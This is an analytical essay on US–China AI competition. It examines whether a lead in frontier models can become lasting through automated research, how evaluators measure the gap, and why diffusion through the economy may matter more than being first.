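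Chinese officials nevertheless want China to lead. In the same instructions, they call for it to "take the lead" in combining AI with the economy. Their manufacturing plan, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem and for contributing "Chinese solutions" to the development of AI. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* concludes that China's planners see new technologies as a source of "geopolitical leverage" as well as growth.

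This is not strictly a contradiction, because a country can make the most popular open-weight models without being able to set other countries' rules. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke expect Beijing to keep supporting such models partly because the models bring goodwill and "soft power" (influence through attraction). But nobody in Beijing can take back a model that a company in Nairobi has already downloaded, while a chip that the company has not yet received is much easier to withhold.

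But the Nairobi company may still turn to Chinese companies for the next version, technical help and the cloud services they sell alongside their free models. David Sacks, when he was Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". A Chinese official who hopes for the widespread use of "Chinese solutions" wants something quite similar. Zhang's complaint about obstruction describes a real American policy, but it does not show how China would behave if it controlled the best chips.

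### Three kinds of rivalry

Chinese and American companies compete for many of the same customers, including American ones, and both governments encourage this rivalry. Airbnb's customer-service agent, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models, which Airbnb's chief executive called "fast and cheap". Chinese companies are also expanding their robotaxi services abroad and preparing to make thousands of humanoid robots. Chan says they are racing in efficiency, adoption and physical products rather than towards AGI. This competition doesn't need a permanent winner, and Airbnb benefits from it whichever country is ahead.

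The rivalry is also military. In the Five-Year Plan, Chinese leaders prioritise the army's shift to "intelligentised" warfare, which Janes, a publisher of defence information, connects with AI, unmanned and autonomous systems, and networked information. In 2017 the State Council already wanted AI to "elevate national defense strength" and civilian and military researchers to share their results. These aims make it hard to treat China's adoption policy as purely economic, since better factory robots and drones could also help its army.

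Neither army needs superintelligence for any of this. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) reject the idea of a race but still describe military AI as "an ongoing accumulation of dangerous capabilities". They object to the idea of a finish line but do not deny the rivalry. A reader can therefore agree that "race" is the wrong metaphor and still be just as worried about Chinese drones near Taiwan.

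The claim that China's government is racing towards superintelligence has much less support. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They point out that AI research still lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also limit their judgment to what China says and does in public. A secret project would not appear in a five-year plan, but it would need many chips and researchers. Both are scarce enough in China that outsiders might notice if they were diverted from other work.

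China has shown some signs of growing interest. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, and the reference to general AI in the Five-Year Plan followed five months later. Reuters has reported that Chinese authorities told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information, which is a small step towards Cold War secrecy. None of this amounts to a crash programme. In September 2026, on the eve of a meeting between Trump and Xi, *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) compared the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon. Rapley added that Beijing did not intend to slow down to spare Americans the dangers of their own systems, which is consistent with either approach.

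The US government has not consistently acted as if it were racing either. In 2024 the United States–China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, but Trump's adviser Sriram Krishnan later called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Rendall and colleagues also note that the government loosened its controls on chips, which it would hardly have done if it were determined to reach superintelligence first. Describing the two countries as racing may overstate how united each side is behind that goal.

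The race narrative could still become more accurate if people act on it. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, even though it is not racing now. Samm Sacks of New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant there complained that the plan's first line, on the race for "global dominance", made it much harder to argue for safety guardrails in China.

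## Does being first bring lasting power?

American companies have built the world's best AI models since 2023, but their lead over Chinese developers has never been much longer than a year. In 2026 most evaluators put it at three to eight months. People who believe that being first brings lasting power expect even a lead this small to become permanent once AI systems do much of the research on their successors. AI has started to speed up that research, at least at one company, but Chinese developers have not yet fallen further behind.

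### How a small lead could become permanent

The argument for a decisive strategic advantage has four steps. Anthropic relied on the first three in its May 2026 policy paper, arguing that a compute advantage "compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead.

1. More compute produces better models. The leader has to keep its advantage in chips, and extra chips have to go on producing better results.
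2. Better models speed up AI research. They have to help with the tasks that hold researchers up, and good ideas must not become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.
3. The gap widens. The leader's research has to accelerate more than its rivals' research does, so the leader must stop rivals from using its best models and methods for the same purpose.
4. The leader gains a decisive strategic advantage. It has to turn better models into weapons, defences or wealth that rivals cannot match or counter, and do so before they catch up.

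The conclusion can be unlikely even if each step is likely. Someone who gives each of the four steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance that all four hold at about 24%.

The best evidence for the second step comes from inside Anthropic. Staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that they were confident that faster growth in training compute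 did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck in the coming year.

The estimate is rough. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace plausible, and its figure fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and research is often messier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could "accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders therefore cannot check the main conclusion.

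METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it "plausible" that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a "naive extrapolation" would bring full recursive self-improvement within a year, but that the estimates could be wrong or researchers could run into bottlenecks.

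But METR measured only one company's pace, not its lead over rivals. The third step would still fail if Anthropic doubled its pace and OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers sped up just as much. Anthropic itself says that Chinese developers use American models as tools in their research.

### Months and points

A lead can be measured by the time a rival needs to catch up or by the difference in what the two sides can do today. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one scale. Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. On this trend, a rival seven months behind trails by about 8 points (14 × 7 ÷ 12), roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

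Now suppose that the leader doubles its pace to 28 points a year. The gap a year later depends on what the rival does.

| Rival's pace | Gap in points after a year | Delay after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles at the same time as the leader's | 8 | 3.5 months |
| Doubles seven months after the leader's | 16 | 7 months |
| Does not change | 22 | 9.5 months |

If the rival goes through the same acceleration seven months later, it stays seven months behind, but the gap in points doubles. A constant lead in time can therefore be a growing lead in capability, which an official who tracked only the delay would miss.

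Which row is most realistic depends largely on who can use the best AI for research. Chinese developers with access to the latest American models can speed up at almost the same time as their American rivals. If American companies keep their strongest models to themselves, Chinese developers must wait until they build their own. It is also unclear whether a gap of 16 points gives the leader twice the advantage of a gap of 8, since the index summarises test scores and does not measure military or economic value.

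### How wide is the gap?

Evaluators disagree about the current gap partly because they compare different models on different tests. Epoch AI compared the best Chinese models with the best American ones up to the end of 2025. In 2026 it compared open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, with closed ones. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, examined the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives figures for September, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates the gap on 3 December.

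| Date | Evaluator | Comparison | Delay | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) | not given |
| January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average | 8 ECI points |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | 8 months | 460 points on CAISI's scale |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models | about 4.4 months | 5 ECI points |
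| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 | 93 days | 31 points on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index |

Epoch AI's two figures for 2026 do not quite fit its own trend, in which scores rise by fewer than 5 points in four months. This is probably partly because the best score rises in jumps. If evaluators measure the delay from the date an American model first passed the Chinese model's score, the delay looks short even when the American model passed it by a wide margin.

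CAISI found the longest delay in 2026 and chose its tests the most carefully. It estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included two that were not public, which are harder for a developer to prepare a model for.

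The gap also varied by subject. In one mathematics competition, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97% of the problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 100%. On a set of hacking challenges, DeepSeek solved only 32% and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. Overall, CAISI's scores imply that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were more than ten times DeepSeek's, so on a task that the Chinese model solved half the time, the American one would succeed more than 90% of the time.

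In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which some people took as the end of the American lead, as in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The model trailed only the two newest American ones on a general index, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), government testers found it "significantly below" the most recent frontier models at hacking. The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, because the delay grows daily until the next Chinese release, when it drops. Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that companies have not released, so the best American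 systems may be further ahead.

Percentages are the least useful measure of the lead. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the American lead in March 2026 at 2.7% and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". That figure matches the 39-point difference on the Arena leaderboard divided by the Chinese model's score of 1,464. But Arena ratings have no natural zero. If the site added 1,000 points to every rating, users would prefer the same models just as often, but the lead would fall to 1.6%. Abiri argues that no lead in AI lasts, citing an earlier edition of the index in which the gap shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The fall is informative, but it does not mean that Chinese models were 98% as capable as American ones.

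### Why leads shrink

Some of the leader's ideas reach rivals through published research and shared software. For example, anyone can use vLLM, a free program that lets the same chips do two to four times as much work when running a language model. Staff also take knowledge with them when they change employers, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. These moves spread ideas among American companies first, and Chinese developers may learn those ideas later or not at all.

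Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets a developer copy a stronger model's abilities without knowing how its makers built it. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had distilled American models, as Anthropic had complained.

Distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking. A developer can copy only what the stronger model reveals, and Anthropic points out that distillation requires at least a certain amount of compute. A company can prevent copying by keeping its best model private, but it then gives up the revenue from selling it. Distillation may also leave weaknesses in the new model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results at hacking.

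Open-weight releases help followers more, since they provide the finished model. Developers who retrain such models for particular tasks often improve on the original, especially when it is small. A follower can therefore start from the best free model instead of building one from scratch. Most of this help currently comes from China, so American developers benefit too.

The compute needed to reach a given level of capability also falls over time. By Epoch AI's estimates, the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which scored 147 on the ECI in July 2025. Four months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 with less than 1% of that compute. Epoch AI calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative, and distillation may have contributed to Moonshot's result. But even if the estimate is several times too high, the follower needed far less compute than the first company.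 This weakens the first step of the argument, because an advantage in chips helps a company reach a level of capability early but may not help it much beyond that.

### Would tighter controls make the lead last?

Anthropic draws a different conclusion from the same facts. It thinks Chinese developers stay close only through distillation and smuggled or rented American chips, so it expects that the measures it supports would make a lead of 12 to 24 months possible by 2028. It cites one analysis in which Huawei's output of AI compute falls to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027, and another in which tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company said that access to restricted American chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference.

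This evidence supports a longer lead, but Anthropic does not show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months. The bottom of that range is close to the longest delay Epoch AI has recorded since 2023. The United States already has about seven times as much AI compute as China, and increasing that to eleven times would be less than a doubling.

In the earlier rough example, if American developers doubled their pace and Chinese developers did not speed up at all, the delay would grow from seven months to about 15 in two years. Anthropic's range is therefore possible by the end of 2028, but only if the controls keep Chinese developers from speeding up too. Anthropic can fairly reply that nobody has yet tried controls without the loopholes. The Commerce Department's November rule on chips in neighbouring countries begins to test this. If Anthropic is right, Chinese models should fall further behind during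 2027.

Critics argue that the controls push China to develop substitutes. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for signs of this on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Around major American policy decisions, programmers made more copies of language-model projects for their own work. The weekly increase was 0.143 copies per project for projects associated with China and 0.012 for those associated with the United States, a difference of about one copy per project every eight weeks. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that need less compute.

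The timing fits the critics' argument, but these are correlations. The field was changing quickly for other reasons, and Chinese planners had promoted open-source software since at least 2015. The argument is even weaker for chips. Anthropic notes that China launched its big chip programmes years before the controls, and its manufacturers still cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. The controls have probably helped preserve the American lead in chips while giving Chinese developers another reason to make models that are cheap and free to download.

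### Chinese models in American companies

Those cheap models have found customers in the United States. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The three companies used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

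Airbnb's assistant, which runs on a customised Chinese model, handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. But Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the assistant runs on servers in the United States and that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. According to the chairmen, American companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and because no American open-weight model can compete on price and performance. This suggests that many buyers do not think the best model is worth the extra cost.

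The chairmen compare this with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress heard warnings about in 2012 and later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. They fear that Beijing wants foreign companies to become dependent, and quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

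The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. The chairmen are right that an adapted and renamed model is harder to trace than a radio on a mast. But they estimate that replacing such a model "can take months of work", while removing Huawei's equipment took years. An American substitute also appeared soon afterwards, when Amazon published the weights of a model called Ergo on 1 December. By Raschka's count, Ergo is about three months behind the Chinese leader. The chairmen's evidence shows that America's lead at the frontier did not secure even its home market, but it does not yet show that China has gained a hold over the companies that use its models.

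### From better models to power

A lead in models brings in money while it lasts. American developers earn far more than Chinese ones, but they have to renew their advantage with each release. Mozilla reported that the best open model scored within three points of the leading closed model on one index, at 60% of the price. Larger economic gains depend on how widely people use AI. Even Anthropic, which considers model intelligence the most important part of the competition, accepts that China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster.

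Turning a lead in AI into military power takes more steps. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that Chinese projects with a lead in AI would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls this argument an "incomplete link chain". The leading country would still have to find the minerals, build the factories, train the units and move the drones to the battlefield. A country with a slightly worse model and many more drone factories might well win. Bauschard thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, which a higher place on a leaderboard may not do.

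Hacking is the clearest case in which a better model can matter almost at once, because hacking needs few factories and little equipment. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws. Anthropic says the model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A lead like this gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have similar tools, but an aggressive leader could use that time to break in.

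That time was short. By September, according to an American developer cited by the House chairmen, the Chinese company Zhipu had an open-weight model that could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. The chairmen concluded that Americans could no longer assume that Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. The gap in this example was about five months, so it is better evidence that a six-month lead was never safe than that the lead has shrunk. Attackers also don't need the best model. The hackers who broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn reportedly used a Chinese tool running on a DeepSeek model.

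A decisive advantage over a nuclear power would be much harder to gain. The leader would have to find and destroy its rival's submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that let almost nothing through. Some analysts worry that superintelligence could do this. Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and others who expect spies to erase any advantage quickly. The leader would struggle to know in advance who was right, because AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles. If it misjudged, it could lose several cities.

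Rivals might act before an American lead becomes decisive. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that China could move against Taiwan, or disrupt American AI development, if its leaders believed that American companies were close to AGI. A war over Taiwan would also threaten the chip supply that the American lead depends on.

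## What changes if AI is seen as a general-purpose technology?

If a lead in AI lasts only months, a country's gains may depend less on who built the best model than on how many people use a good one well. Economists and political scientists who compare AI to electricity expect this. A government that agreed would put training, standards, public services and small firms ahead of building the largest models. It might still be trying to beat other countries, because the best-known version of their theory is about how countries become great powers.

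### Why electric motors took forty years

*General Purpose Technologies* (1995), by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, gives the standard definition of a general-purpose technology as one that is widely used, steadily improves and leads to further inventions. Those further inventions matter most for how fast the technology spreads. A better chip, for instance, makes it worth designing a better hearing aid.

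This link between inventions makes the technology valuable but can also slow its development. A company that designs hearing aids adds to the demand for chips, which gives chipmakers a reason to improve their products, but the company receives none of the chipmakers' extra profit. Chipmakers receive only part of what their improvements are worth to people who are hard of hearing. Both therefore invest less than would be best for the whole economy, and each may wait for the other to invest first.

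In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David, an economic historian, answered in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of electricity. Thomas Edison had opened a power station in New York in 1882, but at the turn of the century electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only around 1920, and factory productivity grew faster in the decade that followed.

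Much of the delay came from the design of existing factories. A central steam engine turned long shafts, and belts connected them to each machine. At first owners kept most of this layout and used electric motors to drive groups of machines, a system called "group drive". The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains in *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers* (2025), a podcast from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, that the large gains came with "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter, single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But few wanted to demolish a steam-powered factory that still made money, and engineers and architects had to learn how to design an electric one. David estimated that the growth in electric motors accounted statistically for about half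 of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

Workers also felt the effects over decades. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) measured changes in the American labour market since 1880 and were surprised to find that 1990 to 2017 was the least disruptive period. Steam and electricity had changed jobs far more than computers did, but slowly. They thought AI could matter as much as those earlier technologies, in which case it was probably too early to judge its effects.

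### Two ways for technology to make a great power

Ding, who teaches at George Washington University, applied this history to international politics in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues against what he calls leading-sector theory. According to Wellisz's (2024) review in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Ding thinks countries competing to control the next big technology are relying on a mistaken account of past industrial revolutions.

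| | Leading-sector mechanism | Diffusion mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| How a country pulls ahead | It dominates a new, fast-growing industry and captures the profits | It spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy |
| When the economy benefits | Almost at once | Often after decades |
| Where growth appears | In one or two industries | In many industries |
| What the country needs most | Brilliant inventors, leading companies and protection against leaks | Many competent engineers, and schools that train them |

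Ding measures success by productivity because he thinks that it is the key to long-term growth and that countries later turn economic leadership into military and political influence. He takes this sequence from the historian Paul Kennedy, whom Wellisz names as one of the popularizers of leading-sector theory. Ding can accept that wealth comes before power while rejecting the usual leading-sector explanation of where the wealth comes from.

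Britain's cotton textile industry is the standard example of a leading sector because it grew so fast during the first industrial revolution. Ding instead attributes Britain's rise to iron machinery, which spread through many British industries. He thinks it spread because Britain had more people with a working knowledge of mechanics than France or the Netherlands, not because it had James Watt. Many of them learned at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes. Ding also found that the Netherlands had access to cheap coal by the time iron machinery took off, which counts against the rival explanation that cheap coal gave Britain its advantage.

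The United States overtook Britain in productivity between 1870 and 1913. Germany did not, although it dominated chemicals, the most scientific industry of the time, and Americans went to German universities for their doctorates. In Ding's account, machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through American manufacturing. American colleges such as MIT also turned chemical processes into a general engineering subject, so oil refiners and food companies, as well as dye makers, could use techniques like crystallisation.

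Japan is the most informative case because leading-sector theory makes the wrong prediction. Japanese companies led in consumer electronics and important parts of the computer industry, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. But computers spread further through the American economy, and according to *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021), the doctoral thesis behind the book, this gap in adoption widened in the 1990s, just as Japan stopped catching up.

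*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a debate over these findings, with four reviews and a reply by Ding. David Kang, a specialist in East Asia, argued that Japan had too few people to match the American economy, however it used computers. Ding replied that he measures power by the size and efficiency of an economy, not by population. In the early 1990s Japan's output per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total output 71%, so he considers Japan to have been a serious challenger.

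Kang's other explanation, that Japan was unwilling to carry out economic reforms, is harder to dismiss. He calculates that growth of 3% a year after 1990 would have given Japan an economy of about $11 trillion in 2019 instead of $6.2 trillion. Ding did not discuss this in his reply. Slow computerisation and slow growth could both have come from the same resistance to change, so the Japanese case is strong evidence against leading-sector theory but weaker evidence for Ding's own theory.

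### The wider test and the case of AI

Ding also tested part of the theory statistically, on many countries besides the great powers. He found that countries with better training in software engineering generally went on to use computers more. This supports the link between skills and diffusion, but it does not test whether diffusion makes a country powerful. That claim still depends on a few historical cases. Causation may also run both ways, since companies that already use computers heavily create demand for programming courses.

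Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of the reviewers, wanted Ding to specify in advance which kinds of training work. Otherwise, people may be tempted to conclude that a country's schools must have been good because a technology spread there. Ding conceded that he had not specified this. Evening lectures worked in one century and computer science degrees in another, and he could say only that both gave useful engineering knowledge to many people.

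Daniel Drezner doubted that anyone can identify a general-purpose technology before it has changed the economy. Ding pointed to a method by the economist Sergio Petralia, who looks for patents that use terms associated with a technology and counts how many fields they belong to. This count can show that inventors are trying a technology in many fields, but not whether their inventions will be worth much.

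For AI, Ding counted the universities that met a low standard for training ordinary AI engineers, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. American universities and companies also publish more AI research together than Chinese ones do. He concluded that the United States was better placed to spread AI through its economy. However, a count of universities is a poor measure of how many engineers graduate, and China's large universities could make up some of the difference. Kang noted a figure in Ding's own book that favours China: 78% of the country's growth between 1978 and 2007 came from higher productivity rather than from more workers and machines. Ding answered that China's productivity was still far below America's.

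### "Normal" technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach similar conclusions by looking at the technology itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they use "normal" to describe AI today, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean unimportant. They reject the view that AI is something like a separate species that may soon become superintelligent and act on its own.

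Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it. Narayanan's World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, give the language model as an example of an invention and a code editor built on it as an example of a product. Early adopters then use the editor to make simple apps. People and organisations adapt their habits to it later, and that stage usually takes longest. A rising test score may show that methods are improving without showing that a product is useful. In fields where mistakes can kill people, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to trail technical ability by decades, because organisations and regulators limit its speed.

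Since April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor have clarified this thesis more than they have changed it. In May they published "AGI is not a milestone", which argues that AI will not have sudden effects once it passes some threshold of ability. In September they published a guide to the original essay, explaining that a normal technology need not be mundane or predictable. They are also expanding the thesis into a book. Authors Alliance's *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026) announced in January that Kapoor would discuss the thesis at a podcast recording.

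The two halves of this argument are independent. A reader could agree with Ding that productivity depends on wide use and still think that AI will one day escape human control. Nor does "normal" mean "unregulated". A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that the argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

### A small calculation

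Suppose country A has better AI models, but country B uses AI more widely. AI raises productivity by 10% in the 20% of A's economy that uses it, and by 8% in the 50% of B's economy that does. If nothing else changes, total output rises by 2% in A (10% × 20%) and by 4% in B (8% × 50%), even though B's models are weaker.

To match B, A would need models that raise productivity by 20% where people use them, because a 20% gain across 20% of the economy is a 4% gain overall. Its models would have to be two and a half times as useful as B's, and anything beyond that would put A ahead. A could also match B by keeping its 10% gain and extending it to 40% of the economy.

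How many months ahead A needs to be depends on how fast AI is becoming more useful. If the gain from using AI doubled every year, A would need to be about 16 months ahead for its models to be two and a half times as useful as B's. That is more than twice the average American lead of seven months that Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025. If the gain doubled every six months, A would need a lead of only about eight months, which is the lead the US government's testing centre found in April 2026. A lead at the frontier therefore matters more the faster AI improves, and people who disagree about the pace of AI will often disagree about how much a lead matters.

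The numbers are invented, and they leave out the cost of building models and retraining workers. They also treat all parts of the economy alike, though a government may care more about a 10% gain in designing missiles than the same gain in selling shoes. And a country does not have to choose between building models and training workers. A could do both, and B might be renting the models it uses from A.

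That last possibility shows a weakness in the comparison with the industrial revolutions. American students could study chemistry in Germany and take the knowledge home. A Chinese company can download a model almost as easily, but it needs chips to run the model for millions of customers, and the United States restricts exports of the best ones. A country that controls an essential supply can slow a rival's diffusion of a technology as well as its research. Wei and Solingen raised this general problem when they asked Ding to say more about dependence on foreign platforms and governments that deliberately block a technology's spread.

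### Where the money would go

Ding told ECIPE that for a general-purpose technology, education policy is industrial policy. He would worry less about elite universities and more about the many others that train average engineers. Such training is in demand. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) found that the number of information technology graduates had grown since 2000 but still fell short of employers' demand, while enrolment in online courses on generative AI rose twelvefold between 2023 and 2025. Many people who enrol in online courses never finish them.

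A subsidy for AI software would be a poor substitute for skills. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, a working paper from the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), reports that companies using AI tend to be more productive than those that do not. But it attributes part of the difference to these companies' skilled staff and other technology. A company without them should not expect the same improvement from buying the same program.

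This is one reason to pay attention to small firms. Ding cites 2015 research by Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal, who found that new technology was spreading faster than before between leading companies in different countries, while the gap between a country's leading companies and the rest had grown. *Connect, adopt, absorb*, by the United Nations intellectual property agency, WIPO, describes a similar pattern among countries. Digital technologies have spread much faster than steam engines did, but the gap in how intensively people use them has widened. A country could therefore have several of the world's best AI companies and many small manufacturers that get little from AI.

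Standards and public services can help with the waiting problem that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described. A hospital that wants AI to read scans has to compare products, connect one to its patient records and know who is responsible for mistakes. If every hospital has to do this alone, most will put off adopting AI. A health service can settle many of these questions once for all of them, and its order may be large enough to persuade developers to make what hospitals need.

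The case for regulation also changes. In the race narrative, regulation mostly slows a country down. Ding suggested to ECIPE that "prudent regulation" could lead people to trust AI more over the long run, and that accidents in a country without it could cause a severe loss of trust. He presented this as a possibility, not a finding, and badly designed rules could just as well delay adoption. According to a course at Aalborg University, Denmark can mostly adapt its existing regulations if AI is normal, but may need entirely new institutions if AI is exceptional.

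The two theories lead to opposite policies on foreign students. An official who wants to protect a leading sector may see a Chinese student in an American laboratory as a possible source of leaks. Ding sees another engineer who could help American companies use AI, and he calls keeping such students out "self-destructive". His argument depends on how many of them stay in the United States, but he does not give that number or say how the government should handle the few who might be spies.

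Politicians have reasons to neglect this agenda even if they believe in it. Drezner objects that a policy whose benefits arrive decades later requires more patience than even the most far-sighted government has. He also complains that Ding's book contains no politics, although the spread of a new technology creates losers as well as winners. Ding accepts part of this, noting that policies to promote diffusion benefit many scattered people, while policies for a leading sector benefit a smaller and more uniform group. For example, Nvidia knows roughly what an export licence is worth to it and can send its chief executive to Washington, while a bakery that will one day hire someone from an evening course doesn't know that the policy affects it.

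### Faster than electricity?

The most common objection to Ding is that AI spreads far faster than electricity did. It needs no new wiring, and people can start using it within minutes. Programmers have adopted it quickly. *AI Writes Nearly One-Third of New Software Code*, from the Austrian university IT:U, describes a study of more than 30 million pieces of Python code. The study found that the share written with AI in the United States rose from about 5% in 2022 to nearly 30% at the end of 2024.

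Ding replies that the delay has become only slightly shorter over time. People also expected computers to raise productivity quickly, but it took decades. He counts intensive use that changes how an organisation works as adoption, but not an employee experimenting with ChatGPT or a Chinese hospital announcing that it has "integrated DeepSeek" as a publicity stunt. Programming is probably an unusually easy case, because programmers already work on computers and can often test an answer immediately. Even there, the productivity gains in the Austrian study went mainly to experienced developers.

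But this reply does not cover the possibility that AI, unlike electricity, could drive its own diffusion by replacing workers. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, whereas an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, and may do a whole job without a worker having to learn a new tool. Wei and Solingen asked whether this possibility makes AI unique, and Ding's response to the reviewers leaves the question open.

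He told ECIPE that he did not expect AI to have a huge effect on productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts it earliest. He dated the present technology from 2012, when a system called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest. A large jump in productivity before 2030 would show that he was wrong about the timing, but it would not refute his main claim, because the country that used AI most widely could still gain the most.

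### Research and war

The objection from automated research is more serious because it concerns the mechanism as well as the timing. If recursive self-improvement kept widening a small lead, even the widest diffusion might not make up for it. Amadori and colleagues call the view that this could happen the "dominance doctrine". They contrast it with a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over many human tasks without overturning the economic and military order. Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor are much closer to the replacement doctrine.

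Research needs chips and energy as well as ideas, but supporters of the dominance doctrine expect AI to loosen those limits too, by helping to design faster chips and produce more of them. No earlier general-purpose technology contributed this much to its own improvement. The finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI, is some evidence for their view. It would bring the calculation above closer to the case in which eight months is enough. But the finding concerns how quickly models improve on well-specified tasks, and their value to a hospital or an army may grow more slowly.

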